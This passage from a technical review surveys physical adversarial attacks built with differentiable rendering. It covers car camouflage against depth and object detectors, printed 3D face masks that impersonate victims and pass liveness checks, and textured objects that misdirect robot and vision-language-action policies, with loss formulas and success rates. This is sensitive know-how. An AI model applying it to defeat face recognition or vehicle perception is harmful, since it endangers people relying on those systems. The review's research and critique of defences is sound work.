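| Manydepth | 0.82 | 1.09 | 3.13 | 6.78 | 25% |
| Robustdepth | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 2.24 | 3% |

Even on the weakest model, the estimated depth of half the car's pixels changed by less than 10 metres, though Zheng and colleagues describe the car as vanishing from the depth map. The estimates from Robustdepth, whose training included simulated bad weather, barely changed. The error measure is also unclear. The paper defines it as the difference from the estimate for an ordinary car, so an unpainted car should have zero error.

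Repeating the seed increased the depth error on Monodepth2 more than simulating the weather did. The error was 7.67 metres with neither, 8.15 with weather effects alone and 11.06 with repetition alone. The same seed also caused errors of 15.07 metres on a bus and 8.37 metres on a pedestrian, while random colours caused errors of about 3 metres on each.

For a physical test, the team covered a 1:24 model of a Tesla with the printed texture and took 300 photographs with a phone. Monodepth2's error was 10.2 metres outdoors and 10.7 indoors, compared with about 1 metre for the ordinary model car. These errors are too large to be distances on a table. They are probably on the scale of a full-size car, because a toy car 40 centimetres away fills as much of the picture as a real car at 9.6 metres. The team didn't photograph a toy car in random colours.

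Some driving systems use vision-language models, which produce text instead of a depth map. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) optimizes a rendered car texture so that such a model answers a normal question about the scene wrongly. The attack is new in the kind of model it targets. The paper also presents putting custom textures on 3D car models as a first in attacks on autonomous driving, but *FCA* had done this in 2021.

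### Matching another person's face

A face recognition network $f$ turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and the system accepts two photographs as the same person if their similarity

$$J(x^a,x^b) = \frac{f(x^a)\cdot f(x^b)}{\lVert f(x^a)\rVert\,\lVert f(x^b)\rVert}$$

exceeds a threshold. An attacker who wants to avoid recognition minimizes $J$ between their own photographs. An attacker who wants to pass as someone else maximizes $J$ with a photograph of that person.

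Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed partial masks for this second purpose in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*. The attacker glues on a printed partial face that covers, for example, the eyes and nose. It needs a realistic shape because many systems use depth or infrared sensors to reject flat photographs.

The obvious method is to optimize the position and colour of every vertex in the mask. Yang and colleagues found that this produced stray vertices and surfaces that passed through themselves, and that the masks transferred poorly. They instead used a 3D morphable model, a statistical model built from real faces. It describes the shape $S$ and colours $T$ of a face as

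$$S = \bar S + B_{id}\,\alpha + B_{exp}\,\beta, \qquad T = \bar T + B_{tex}\,\tau,$$

where $\bar S$ and $\bar T$ are averages and each column of a matrix $B$ is one typical way in which faces differ. The attack changes only the coefficients: 80 for identity ($\alpha$), 64 for expression ($\beta$) and 80 for colour ($\tau$).

Suppose raising one identity coefficient by 1 moves the nose forward by 2 mm and the cheeks by 0.5 mm. Moving the nose forward lowers the loss by 0.03 per millimetre, but moving the cheeks forward raises it by 0.04 per millimetre. If the optimizer could move each vertex freely, it would move the nose forward and the cheeks back. The gradient for the coefficient is 2 × (−0.03) + 0.5 × 0.04 = −0.04, so the optimizer raises the coefficient and both move forward, as they do from one real face to another.

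In digital tests, Yang and colleagues optimized masks against the network ArcFace and tried them on a commercial recognition service. Masks over the eyes and nose succeeded in 75% of cases with free vertices and 87% with coefficients. For masks over the eyes alone, the rates were 28% and 54%. Adding smoothness penalties to the free vertices hardly changed either rate, so smoothness alone does not explain the advantage of using coefficients.

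The starting point also affected the success rate. With another network as the white-box model, masks fooled the service in 45% of cases when optimization started from random shapes and colours, and in 85% when it started from the victim's face in the attacker's pose. This raises the question of how often an ordinary mask of the victim would fool the service without any optimization.

The physical test doesn't settle this question, because it compares the masked face with the attacker's bare face. The team printed masks for 50 pairs of attacker and victim. On average, three commercial services rated the bare faces 22%, 9% and 24% similar to the victim, and the masked faces 82%, 84% and 75%. These averages are not success rates. Four services that check for fake faces each accepted between 41 and 48 of the 50 masks.

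Two phones and two door-entry systems, which combine recognition with such checks, were harder to fool. One device accepted 23 of 50 masks, and the others accepted 6, 7 and 3 out of 10. A low success rate offers less protection here than it would against a painted car, because the attacker needs only one match and can usually try again. However, the ten attempts on each of those three devices used different pairs, so they don't show whether retrying the same mask would help.

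An attacker can also search for an effective camera angle instead of altering the face. *RenderBender* describes a method by Shahreza and Marcel that reconstructs a 3D face from the numerical template a recognition system stores, then optimizes the camera angle so that the face can be used for impersonation, either as a printed photograph or on a screen.

### Actions that change the next image

3D²Fool has to cause a depth error in each image separately, and an adversarial mask needs only one match from a face recognition system. A robot arm acts on each camera image, and its movement changes the next one. An adversarial texture must therefore keep working on views that result from its earlier effects on the robot. The robot also has another chance to correct itself at every step.

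*Beyond the Patch* attacks a control network, or policy, that guides a robot's gripper to a soup can using a camera on the wrist. In one version of the attack, the texture of a nearby mustard bottle pushed the robot's movements away from the correct ones. The policy recovered once the bottle left the camera's view, and the robot still reached the can in 85% of trials.

The successful version steers the gripper towards the bottle, which keeps the bottle in view. Let $v$ be the direction in which the gripper would point after its next movement, $p$ its position then, and $u$ the vector from there to the bottle's position $p_{adv}$. The main loss is

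$$\mathcal{L}_{pose} = 1-\frac{v\cdot u}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert} + 0.1\,\lVert p_{adv}-p\rVert .$$

With this loss and a small extra term that draws the network's attention to the bottle, the robot failed to reach the can in 82% of trials and went to the bottle in 80%. The views used for optimization came from short runs in which the robot reacted to the current texture. The optimization began with distant views, which show only coarse patterns, then moved to close ones. Using all distances from the start lowered the robot's failure rate to 75%.

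The researchers then printed a cube and a cylinder and tested them with a real Fetch robot in two settings, with 30 trials for each combination. The robot missed its goal in 60% to 77% of trials and went to the adversarial object in 50% to 73%. They don't report a failure rate for plain objects, but a robot that failed for other reasons would probably not go to the adversarial object this often.

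### One texture for a whole task

Chen and colleagues attacked vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their method, Tex3D, pastes an nvdiffrast image of the target object into a scene drawn by MuJoCo. To line up the two, it sends each vertex $\tilde v$ through the simulator's own matrices,

$$v_{clip} = P_t\,V_t\,M_t\,\tilde v ,$$

where $M_t$ places the object in the scene at step $t$, $V_t$ converts to the camera's viewpoint, and $P_t$ projects onto the image. It copies the object's reflectance from MuJoCo along with the lights.

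With ordinary textures, the robot's failure rate in the combined images was within 1.2 percentage points of its rate in MuJoCo's own images. Accurate alignment strengthened the attack. Tex3D made the OpenVLA model fail in 88% of trials, compared with 77% without matched lighting and 66% without matched geometry. Rendering the entire scene in nvdiffrast gave a failure rate of 85%, and each step took more than three times as long.

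A task can last hundreds of frames, and some matter more than others. Tex3D looks for moments when the scene changes quickly. A pretrained image network turns each frame into a list of features $f_t$, from which the program computes a speed and a change of speed:

$$v_t = \tfrac12\lVert f_{t+1}-f_{t-1}\rVert, \qquad a_t = |v_t-v_{t-1}| .$$

It rescales both to run from 0 to 1 over the task, takes the larger as the score $s_t$, and gives each frame a weight proportional to $e^{s_t/\tau}$. *R-PGA* uses the same kind of formula for difficult conditions. In a sample task, Chen and colleagues list a weight of 0.90 for grasping the object and 0.20 for the start and the end. Weights from this formula should add up to 1 over the task, so these may be scores. Using equal weights instead lowered the failure rate from 88% to 82%.

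The untargeted attack maximizes the weighted difference between the robot's movements and those it would make with an ordinary object. The targeted attack minimizes the difference from movements that the designer chose. Both optimize one colour per mesh vertex and blend between vertices, which keeps the pattern smooth. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks:

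| Model | Ordinary object | Random noise | Optimized on one frame | Tex3D, untargeted | Tex3D, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24% | 31% | 69% | 88% | 91% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 7% | 64% | 76% | 79% |
| π0 | 5% | 11% | 53% | 72% | 73% |
| π0.5 | 3% | 7% | 45% | 69% | 71% |

The highest rate for any group was 96.7%, for OpenVLA on tasks that test spatial relations. Optimizing over the whole task clearly helped, but an untargeted texture optimized on a single frame achieved 64% to 82% of the total increase. The views within a task may be similar enough for much of the effect to carry over from one frame to the others.

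Chen and colleagues also 3D-printed objects for a real Franka Panda arm with a single colour camera and ran 100 trials per task. With the objects in shifted positions, the arm failed in about 67% of trials. Failure rates were 41% to 51% with a flat patch and 50% to 57% with a patch optimized with EOT. The comparison doesn't include ordinary printed objects, so it shows the texture's advantage over patches better than its total effect.

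### Failure without control

Tex3D needs a new texture for each task, but in *UniTexture*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) optimized one texture for a plate or a bowl over all ten tasks in a LIBERO group. They adjusted the lights and materials in PyTorch3D until an ordinary object matched the simulator's images, instead of copying the simulator's light settings, and then kept the adjusted settings fixed.

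They aimed for one specific error, an upward command of +1 on a scale from −1 to 1. OpenVLA picks each part of a movement from a list of discrete values, so the loss is the usual one for a targeted attack on a classifier. The model π0.5 instead starts from random noise $\epsilon$ and gradually turns it into a series of movements. For a target movement $A^*$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, the program gives the model a mixture and the texture tries to make it predict a particular velocity:

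$$x_t = t\epsilon + (1-t)A^*, \qquad u_t = \epsilon - A^* .$$

If the noise is −0.4, the target +1 and the time 0.5, the mixture is 0.3 and the desired velocity is −1.4. A predicted velocity of −0.6 implies a command of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The loss is the squared error in velocity, 0.64, and gradient descent on it changes the texture to bring the command closer to 1.

Across both models, two objects and two groups of tasks, the average success rate fell from 90.0% to 48.4%. To test whether the texture steered the robot, Dai and colleagues computed the action the model would have taken at every step from the same position with an unaltered image. On the spatial tasks, the textures raised π0.5's upward command by an average of 0.11 for the plate and 0.18 for the bowl. In one failed run, the arm alternated between moving up and trying to come back down.

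With OpenVLA, by contrast, the bowl texture reduced success on spatial tasks from 84% to 25% but moved the arm slightly downward on average. Covering the bowl in random noise reduced success to 53%, so OpenVLA seems to fail partly because it handles unfamiliar surfaces badly, whatever the texture was designed to do. Tex3D's targeted failure rates are ambiguous for the same reason. Chen and colleagues report that the attacked movements were close to the ones the attacker chose, but don't report how close the movements were with an ordinary object.

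The target direction also affects the failure rate. With the plate texture, π0.5 succeeded in 33% of spatial tasks when the target direction was upward and 91% when it was downward, probably because the arm has to move down to the object anyway.

Textures that Chen and colleagues designed for OpenVLA caused failure rates of 28% to 37% on π0.5, while those from Dai and colleagues caused only 3% to 8%. Textures that Dai and colleagues designed for π0.5 reduced OpenVLA's success rate to between 26% and 61%, but OpenVLA's sensitivity to random noise explains part of that drop. Dai and colleagues tested their textures only in simulation, with the object pasted into the robot's camera images.

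## Why fabricated objects differ from their renderings

A designer optimizes an object in a renderer, but a physical test uses photographs of a copy made by a printer, tailor or sign shop. Changing only the renderer can make an attack fail, as happened to MeshAdv's meshes in Mitsuba, and manufacturing adds further errors. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt pattern, for example, worked less often when filmed than in digital tests.

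A matte renderer computes a colour as the albedo $\rho$ times the shading $s$. A photograph is closer to

$$c = \rho'\,(s + \Delta s) + h,$$

where $\rho'$ is the albedo of whatever ink ended up at that point. The term $\Delta s$ is the shading error from shadows, bounced light and wrongly tilted surfaces, and $h$ is light that the surface reflects as gloss. These errors do different kinds of damage. If two neighbouring patches share a shading error, both get brighter or darker and the ratio between them stays the same. Gloss shrinks the ratio, and a misplaced print puts the wrong patch in front of the camera.

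### Gloss

A matte renderer gives two neighbouring patches with albedos of 0.6 and 0.2 a brightness ratio of 3 to 1 under light of strength 1. If a highlight adds 0.5 to both, they become 1.1 and 0.7, and the ratio drops to about 1.6 to 1. A camera that can't record values above 1 clips the brighter patch, which reduces the ratio to about 1.4 to 1. On plastic or varnish, the highlight also has the colour of the lamp, not the ink, so differences in hue fade too.

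Gloss gets much stronger at shallow angles. A common approximation for the reflected share of light is

$$F = F_0 + (1-F_0)(1-\cos\theta)^5,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the viewing direction and the surface normal, and $F_0$ is about 0.04 for plastic and varnish. The surface reflects 4% of the sky head-on, 7% at 60° and 41% at 80°. Under an evenly bright sky, the two patches have a ratio of about 2.7 to 1 from directly in front but only 1.7 to 1 at 80°. A camera behind a windscreen sees the bonnet of another car at such angles. Vehicle textures already did badly from low cameras in simulation, and reflections of the sky on a glossy wrap could make this worse.

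In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had trouble with strong highlights even inside a renderer. Their method, PAV-Camou, has to find which pixels of a car belong to the printed area. They gave the printed and unprinted parts two different greys, but under strong light, reflections made some of the bodywork as bright as the doors. They solved this by turning off all directional lamps for that step, but a designer can't turn off directional light on a real street.

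Choosing a matte surface is a simpler way to avoid gloss. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports tests with matte film on a 1:18 model car. But a rough matte surface reflects more light back towards the lamp than a constant BRDF predicts. This mostly changes the brightness of a whole panel, so it should harm a pattern less than a highlight does.

### Shadows and bounced light

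A shadow can reverse which of two colours looks brighter. Suppose a patch with an albedo of 0.4 is in full sun, where the shading is 1, and its neighbour with an albedo of 0.8 is in the shadow of a wing mirror, where the shading is 0.3. Their brightnesses are 0.4 and 0.24, so the lighter paint looks darker. The shadow's edge also adds a line that the designer didn't plan. Randomly brightening or darkening the whole image during optimization doesn't make a pattern robust to this, because it changes both patches together.

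Bounced light is usually weaker than direct light, but it is tinted by the surfaces it reflects off. If a grey car door with an albedo of 0.5 receives direct light of 0.5 in each channel, it has a brightness of 0.25. Red paving nearby might add light of (0.12, 0.04, 0.04), which changes the door's colour to (0.31, 0.27, 0.27). The tint is strongest near the ground and fades further up, so a single colour correction for the whole car can't remove it.

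*R-PGA* uses a splat model that stores indirect light in spherical harmonics and accounts for blocked light with a visibility term. The attack changes only the albedo, so light that bounced off the original paint presumably stays in the model after the paint has changed.

### The spectrum and strength of light

Most renderers describe light and albedo with three numbers each and multiply them channel by channel. In a real camera, channel $k$ records

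$$c_k = \int E(\lambda)\,\rho(\lambda)\,S_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda,$$

where $E$ is the light at wavelength $\lambda$, $\rho$ the reflectance of the ink and $S_k$ the sensitivity of the sensor. Two inks can match under one lamp and differ under another.

In a simplified case, the red channel consists of two equally sensitive bands. One ink reflects 0.8 in the first band and 0.2 in the second, and another reflects 0.5 in both. Under a lamp that is equally strong in both bands, each ink has a red value of 0.5. Under a lamp that puts 90% of its red light into the first band, the first ink rises to 0.74 and the second stays at 0.5. A renderer with one red value per ink can't reproduce this difference at any lamp brightness.

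Dimmer light also makes a photograph noisier. Halving the light halves the brightness of every patch, though a longer exposure can restore the image. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a random error of about 1%, while one that collects 100 has an error of about 10%. This noise can hide a pattern that depends on small colour differences, but strong contrasts remain visible in dimmer light.

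### Inside and on the surface of a print

Some colour 3D printers build objects from translucent resins. *Pushing the Limits of 3D Color Printing* (2015) explains that light can enter such a print at one point, scatter inside it and leave at another. This effect, known in flat printing as optical dot gain, blurs the texture in the material itself, so a sharper camera doesn't help. Suppose two neighbouring stripes have albedos of 0.8 and 0.2, and 20% of the light leaving each has crossed over from the other. Their apparent albedos are then 0.68 and 0.32, and the ratio between them falls from 4:1 to about 2:1.

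The print's surface isn't smooth. Photographs in *Pushing the Limits of 3D Color Printing* show relief left by the printer's roller. Tiny ridges tilt the surface in different directions, which spreads out highlights and can make their brightness depend on which way the object is turned. A printer with layers 0.1 mm thick also leaves a step roughly every 0.6 mm on a 10° slope. These steps matter little for a bold colour pattern but could hide the fine dents of an attack that changes only the shape.

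Inks and cameras add colour errors as well. Athalye and colleagues found large errors that varied from print to print, even in the best colour 3D prints they could buy. Cameras then adjust exposure and white balance automatically, sharpen edges and compress the image. Their limited resolution can also make fine detail vanish or turn into false patterns. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* gives this as the reason for penalizing abrupt changes between neighbouring texels.

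### Shape errors and flat prints on curved bodies

A shape error does more harm to a narrow feature than to a wide one. An error of 0.5 mm over a distance of 10 mm tilts the surface by about 2.9°. With the lamp at 60° to the normal, as in the earlier shading example, a tilt towards the lamp raises the shading from 0.65 to 0.68. A deliberate dent 1 mm deep over the same distance would raise it to 0.71, so the error's effect is half as large as the intended one. Over 100 mm, the same error tilts the surface by only 0.3°, so broad changes of shape are easier to manufacture than fine ones.

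For most vehicles, the shape already exists and has to be covered with a flat print. A sheet can wrap around a cylinder without stretching, but not around a surface that curves in two directions. A circular sheet with a radius of 15 cm has an edge 94.2 cm long, but on a dome with a radius of 30 cm, that edge has to fit a circle only 90.4 cm around. The fitter has to compress, fold or cut away the other 3.8 cm. For a sheet of radius $r$ on a dome of radius $R$, the excess is roughly $r^2/(6R^2)$ of the edge length, so halving the sheet's width cuts the distortion to a quarter. However, smaller sheets need more seams, and each seam can be misaligned.

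Liu and colleagues tried to reduce this distortion before optimizing the pattern. In the modelling program Maya, they started from the centre of each surface and moved the surrounding UV points until the flat map stretched as little as possible. The optimizer then worked on a map that they could print and stick onto the car. They tested this step, and the realistic rendering of the unprinted parts, with a 1:20 Chevrolet Impala on a turntable. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector found the car:

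| Pattern on the model car | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | SSD | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 62.5% | 84.1% | 80.7% |
| Random blocks | 81.8% | 44.3% | 95.5% | 69.3% |
| PAV-Camou, complete | 9.1% | 1.1% | 70.5% | 20.5% |
| Without the UV adjustment | 45.5% | 79.5% | 81.8% | 47.7% |
| Optimized with PyTorch3D alone | 50.0% | 78.4% | 77.3% | 39.8% |

The experiment is unusual in testing these changes on a physical object, and the differences for Faster R-CNN are too large to dismiss. But YOLOv3 detected both reduced versions more often than the unpatterned car, and distortion alone doesn't explain that. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of 88 frames, and neighbouring frames from a turntable look alike. Printing several independently optimized versions would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

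PAV-Camou also had an advantage in the comparison with older attacks, because several of them store a separate colour for each triangle and the team had to cut their patterns out of printed renderings of the car. The comparison therefore measures how easy a pattern is to manufacture as well as how well it misleads a detector. The paper's abstract describes the camouflage as suitable for real vehicles, but the physical tests used only the scale model.

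### Seven versions of a toy car

*R-PGA* provides a wider comparison of printed textures. The team put stickers on a 1:24 Audi Q5 and took about 1,200 photographs for each method, from all sides and from 30° and 60° above the horizontal. YOLOv3 was the victim model. The table gives its AP@0.5 at three light levels:

| Texture | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
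| Unmodified | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| DTA | 0.787 | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.833 |
| GRAC | 0.614 | 0.450 | 0.816 | 0.627 |
| GCAC | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 | 0.562 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.453 | 0.345 |
| ACTIVE | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 | 0.328 |
| R-PGA | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 | 0.284 |

R-PGA was the most effective at every light level. The paper calls RAUCA-E2E the best competitor and reports a lead of 6.1 points over it, but ACTIVE ranks higher than RAUCA-E2E in the paper's table, and R-PGA's lead over ACTIVE is 4.4 points. Each texture apparently had one printed car, so a lead of this size could depend on how well each set of stickers turned out.

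The results for GCAC are more surprising. In normal light it was slightly more effective than ACTIVE, but in low light the AP@0.5 for the car it covered rose from 0.235 to 0.815. In Liang and colleagues' simulator tests, that figure had stayed between 2% and 5% in all five weather settings. The simulated weather tests therefore poorly predicted how this texture would perform under real lamps. Low light must have weakened the pattern rather than made the photographs hard to interpret in general, because YOLOv3 detected the unmodified car equally well at all three light levels.

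Poorly fitted stickers can't explain the change, since they would also have weakened GCAC in normal light, but they may have affected its average. Liang and colleagues used an Audi E-Tron in simulation and for their printed models, while the new test used a Q5. If the testers adapted the old texture to the new body instead of optimizing it again, parts of the pattern would have ended up in the wrong places. ACTIVE repeats a small pattern over any vehicle, so a change of car should affect it less. But DTA also repeats its pattern, and it hardly worked.

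### Comparing the toy with the simulation

The difference between a texture's toy-car score and its simulated score does not isolate the effect of fabrication. With YOLOv3, the difference is 26 points for R-PGA (28.4% minus 2.3%) but 39 points for the unmodified car (91.3% minus 52.5%), which has no adversarial print that could have gone wrong.

The difference between the simulated and toy results comes largely from the choice of views. The simulated test included views from directly above, in which detectors often miss ordinary cars, while the toy test used only 30° and 60°. The toy test also had different backgrounds, distances and light. Dividing each score by that of the unmodified car doesn't fix the problem. By that measure, ACTIVE left 37% of the original AP@0.5 in simulation and 36% on the toy, while GCAC left 23% and 62%. ACTIVE may still have lost effectiveness when printed, because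 the toy test left out the low views in which textures tend to do worst.

The rankings also differ. GCAC and GRAC were more effective than ACTIVE against YOLOv3 in simulation but less effective on average on the toy car. Comparing rankings is safer than subtracting scores because the test changed in the same way for every texture, but it still mixes the effects of printing with those of the new views. To isolate the effect of fabrication, a team would have to photograph the printed car and then render the same car with the same camera, pose, background and measured light. It could then change one thing at a time, for example by replacing the intended albedo in the rendering with the albedo measured on the stickers.

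### What scale models leave out

A scale model preserves some of a full-size car's appearance. Perspective stays the same if the camera distance shrinks by the same factor as the car, and matte shading under a distant lamp depends only on angles. At 1:24, the distances of 20 to 50 cm in the toy-car test correspond to 4.8 to 12 metres. Small models also make control experiments affordable, since few teams could wrap seven real cars.

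Light travels the same distance inside a given material whether the car is full size or a scale model. A pattern block 10 cm wide on a real door is about 4 mm wide at 1:24. If light travels 0.5 mm inside a translucent print, that is 12% of the small block's width but 0.5% of the large one's. *Redefining A in RGBA* (2017), which proposes a way to specify translucency in 3D printing, illustrates this effect by rendering a statue of one material at heights of 130 cm and 15 cm. Printer dots, glue marks and misplaced stickers also have a larger effect on a small object. An error of 1 mm on the model corresponds to 2.4 cm on the real car. In these respects, a scale model can make a pattern look less effective than it would be at full size.

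The small test is easier in other respects. Rain, dirt and vibration are usually missing, and the fitter doesn't have to work around full-size door gaps or stretch film over a bumper. *RenderBender* notes that covering large surfaces is expensive, so some researchers put stickers on only a small area, such as a door. But an indoor lamp might be 50 cm from one end of the toy and 70 cm from the other, which gives the far end about half as much light, whereas sunlight is equally strong along a real car. The toy also reflects a room instead of the sky, and a camera 20 cm away may not be able to keep a 20 cm car in focus from end to end.

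*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a test in which camouflage is projected onto matte 3D-printed cars 18 cm long instead of being printed. This allows quick tests on a solid shape, but a projector only adds light, so it can't make a surface darker than it already is under the room's lighting. Projection also doesn't test ink, gloss or the fit of a sticker. The paper doesn't report an AP@0.5 because there were too few photographs for a reliable figure.

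### A full-size printed car

Clothing tests are full-size by nature, and Lou and colleagues put stickers on a real Volkswagen. More recently, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a real Audi in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*. Their attack, BEVCA, targets systems that combine images from several cameras into an overhead map of the surroundings. They printed the UV texture, stuck it onto the car and recorded it with a six-camera platform. They collected 150 samples each for BEVCA, ordinary paint and CNCA, an older texture by the same team.

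The success rate is the share of cars detected with ordinary paint that the system no longer detects with the texture. On BEVFormer-base, the model whose gradients the attacks used, the rate was 49.6% for BEVCA and 30.0% for CNCA. On three other models, it was 42% to 64% for BEVCA and 29% to 43% for CNCA. An attack can therefore still work on a full-size car despite errors in printing and fitting the texture.

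The size of the effect is less certain. In simulation, CNCA lowered BEVFormer-base's average precision only from 61.8% to 56.7%, so a 30% success rate on the real car is surprisingly high. Some of that 30% may come from ordinary variation between recordings, or from the system's unfamiliarity with bold patterns in general. Recording the plain car twice would show how many detections disappear by chance, and recording a car in random colours would test the second explanation.

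The simulated and physical tests again count detections differently, the first by the distance between the centres of the predicted and true positions and the second by overlap. Lyu and colleagues also had to train the models on 500 simulated samples before the simulated test, because models trained on real streets did badly on CARLA's images. They name lighting and UV map deformation as causes of the remaining gap between simulation and reality, but leave measuring them to future work.

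### Measuring the surface

*Physical Adversarial Textures that Fool Visual Object Tracking* (2019) comes closer to a measurement of a displayed texture. Before each real-world test, the researchers showed the camera a target with known colours and fitted a straight line for each colour channel:

$$c_{\text{camera}} = g\,c_{\text{texture}} + o .$$

For example, if texture values of 0.2 and 0.8 appear as 0.25 and 0.61 in the photograph, the gain $g$ is 0.6 and the offset $o$ is 0.13. The optimizer can then use colours as they appear in the room.

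This model represents the combined effect of the ink or display, the lamp and the camera with two numbers per color channel. It works only because the researchers assumed a matte surface and one distant light, and set the exposure so that no pixel reached its maximum value. It can't predict a highlight that moves with the camera. Predicting one would require measuring reflectance from many angles, ideally on the same film and ink that will cover the finished object. A designer could then put the measured reflectance function (BRDF) into the renderer instead of guessing a roughness value.

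### Comparing the remedies

If a designer has no measurements, the easiest protection is to sample a wide range of errors. Athalye and colleagues did this for the turtle and baseball, and called their own model of rendering and photography a "crude approximation". An earlier attack with printed eyeglass frames instead used a colour map to correct for the printer's errors. Such a map works only if the errors repeat, and the errors in Athalye and colleagues' prints varied too much.

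Wide ranges usually make the pattern more visible, and they protect only against the kinds of error sampled. In the turtle's optimization, the two additive errors together could brighten a colour by at most 0.3, well below the highlight of 0.5 in the gloss example. They also applied to the whole image, while a highlight covers only part of it. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* adds a local error by hiding random blocks of the texture before each rendering. This is meant to prepare the texture for objects that cover part of the car, but it should also help when a highlight washes out one area.

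A renderer that models materials and light can represent gloss and moving shadows directly, as long as the material and lighting values are right. PAV-Camou's physical results support more realistic rendering, although CARLA rendered only the unprinted parts of the car. PyTorch3D rendered the pattern, with random changes in brightness and contrast. But a more detailed light model doesn't guarantee a robust print. GRAC also models how light interacts with the scene, and it did worse than ACTIVE at every light level on the toy car.

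Photographs capture the real body, including its dents, and the place where it will stand, but not the finish of a print that doesn't exist yet. *R-PGA* marks the area to be covered with plain stickers before the reconstruction. If the stickers are made of the same film as the final print, the fitted roughness also applies to the print. If they aren't, the renderer may treat a glossy print as matte. The designer could also photograph the first finished print, correct the model and print again, but this requires covering the object twice.

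Giving difficult conditions more weight helped R-PGA in simulation, but on the toy car its AP@0.5 still rose from 0.185 in normal light to 0.364 in low light. Its AP@0.5 varied by 18 points across the three light levels, compared with 15 for ACTIVE. R-PGA can choose only among conditions that the renderer reproduces, so it can't prepare a texture for scattering inside the ink or a badly placed sticker unless the designer models those errors.

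## Unseen models, complete systems and defences

Most of the high attack success rates so far come from tests on single images and older detectors such as YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. An attacker on a real road would have to fool a detector they can't examine, in a car that doesn't depend on any single detection.

### Newer detectors

*R-PGA* also tested its car texture, designed using only YOLOv3's gradients, on DINO and GLIP, two larger detectors that it calls vision foundation models. The texture almost eliminated YOLOv3's detections, but it lowered DINO's AP@0.5 only from 89.9% to 74.2% and GLIP's from 93.9% to 67.5%.

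Average precision can't exceed the share of cars that a detector finds at its lowest confidence threshold, so DINO still found at least 74% of the cars and GLIP at least 67%. The paper concludes that the texture compromises "even the most advanced large-scale vision systems", which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

R-PGA's lead over older textures also shrank. The best of them left DINO at 76.7% and GLIP at 68.9%, only 2.5 and 1.4 points above R-PGA. It isn't clear which textures these were, because the same YOLOv3 figures for five older methods appear under different names in this comparison and the paper's main one. For example, 19.3% belongs to ACTIVE in one and to DTA in the other. The DINO and GLIP figures are under the right names if only the YOLOv3 row is out of order, but not if the column headings are wrong. The figures for R-PGA and the unmodified car agree in both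 comparisons.

### Attacking what the models share

A texture optimized to lower one detector's confidence scores may exploit quirks of that detector's final layers. Lyu and colleagues instead attacked the overhead grid of features that many multi-camera systems compute before they draw any boxes. The team rendered each simulated scene with the textured car and again without any car, and minimized the difference between the two grids:

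$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\big|B^{\text{car}}_i - B^{\text{empty}}_i\big| .$$

Here $B^{\text{car}}$ and $B^{\text{empty}}$ are the features with and without the car, and the mask $M$ selects the part of the grid around the car's true position. When the loss is zero, the features in that part of the grid are the same as those for an empty road.

The mask is essential because the car takes up only about 3% of the grid. Without it, the victim model BEVFormer-base had an average precision of 61.2%, barely below the 61.8% for ordinary paint. With the mask, average precision fell to 19.1%. A texture optimized on the detector's final scores lowered it only to 56.4%, even though the designers had white-box access to this model. The new loss therefore made the attack stronger in general, not only in transfer to other models.

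Four of the models that the designers hadn't used are variants of the same detector, so they are an easy test of transfer, but the results still varied. Average precision fell from 72.1% to 28.5% on the "small" variant, but only from 51.4% to 38.1% on "tiny", where the team's older texture had already lowered it to 40.4%. Three models with different designs, which label areas of the overhead map instead of drawing boxes, are better evidence of transfer. Their overlap with the true vehicle area fell from 51–61% to 25–31%. However, the team had adapted all these models to the simulator with the same 500 samples, which may have made them more alike than separately developed systems.

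### Printing an image on a virtual pillow

Differentiable rendering can also improve the transfer of flat adversarial images. *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (Byun, Cho and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that people can recognize a picture printed on a mug even when it is bent, shaded and partly hidden. If an adversarial image really looks like the target class to a network, the network should also recognize that class when the image is printed on an object.

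At each step, their program picks a package, a pillow or a book at random and pastes the current adversarial image onto part of its texture map. PyTorch3D renders the object with a random light, from a distance that varies by 20% and from angles up to 35° from the front. The program adds a random background, passes the result to a white-box classifier, and backpropagates the gradient through the renderer to the flat image. After 300 steps, it discards the 3D object. *RenderBender* lists this work among attacks on the textures of several objects, but the output is an ordinary image file in which no pixel has changed by more than 16 of 255 levels.

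Byun and colleagues designed images on four classifiers and tested each set on nine others. The average targeted success rate was 47.0%, compared with 28.3% for the best earlier combination of methods on each source model. The improvement was largest where transfer had been hardest. For images designed on Inception-v3 and tested on DenseNet-121, success rose from 11.9% to 52.5%.

The 47.0% also depends on averaging gradients over neighbouring images, which slowed the attack to 57 to 72 seconds per image. Without this step, the attack averaged 37.6% over the same 36 pairs of models and took 6 to 9 seconds per image. The strongest earlier combinations took 9 to 32 seconds, so the rendering improved transfer even with less computing time.

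Success also depended on the choice of object. With DenseNet-121 as the source model and VGG-16 as the target, the success rate was 64% with the pillow alone and 24% with a T-shirt. Using all six available objects worked slightly less well than using the best three.

The method is a form of EOT. Its random views prevent the image from fitting one network too closely, whereas the turtle's designers needed them to handle a moving camera. Designers of car textures already render many views. Byun and colleagues' results suggest that varying the shape under the pattern might also improve transfer, which would be an advantage of patterns like ACTIVE's that have to fit many vehicles.

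### Models that combine images and text

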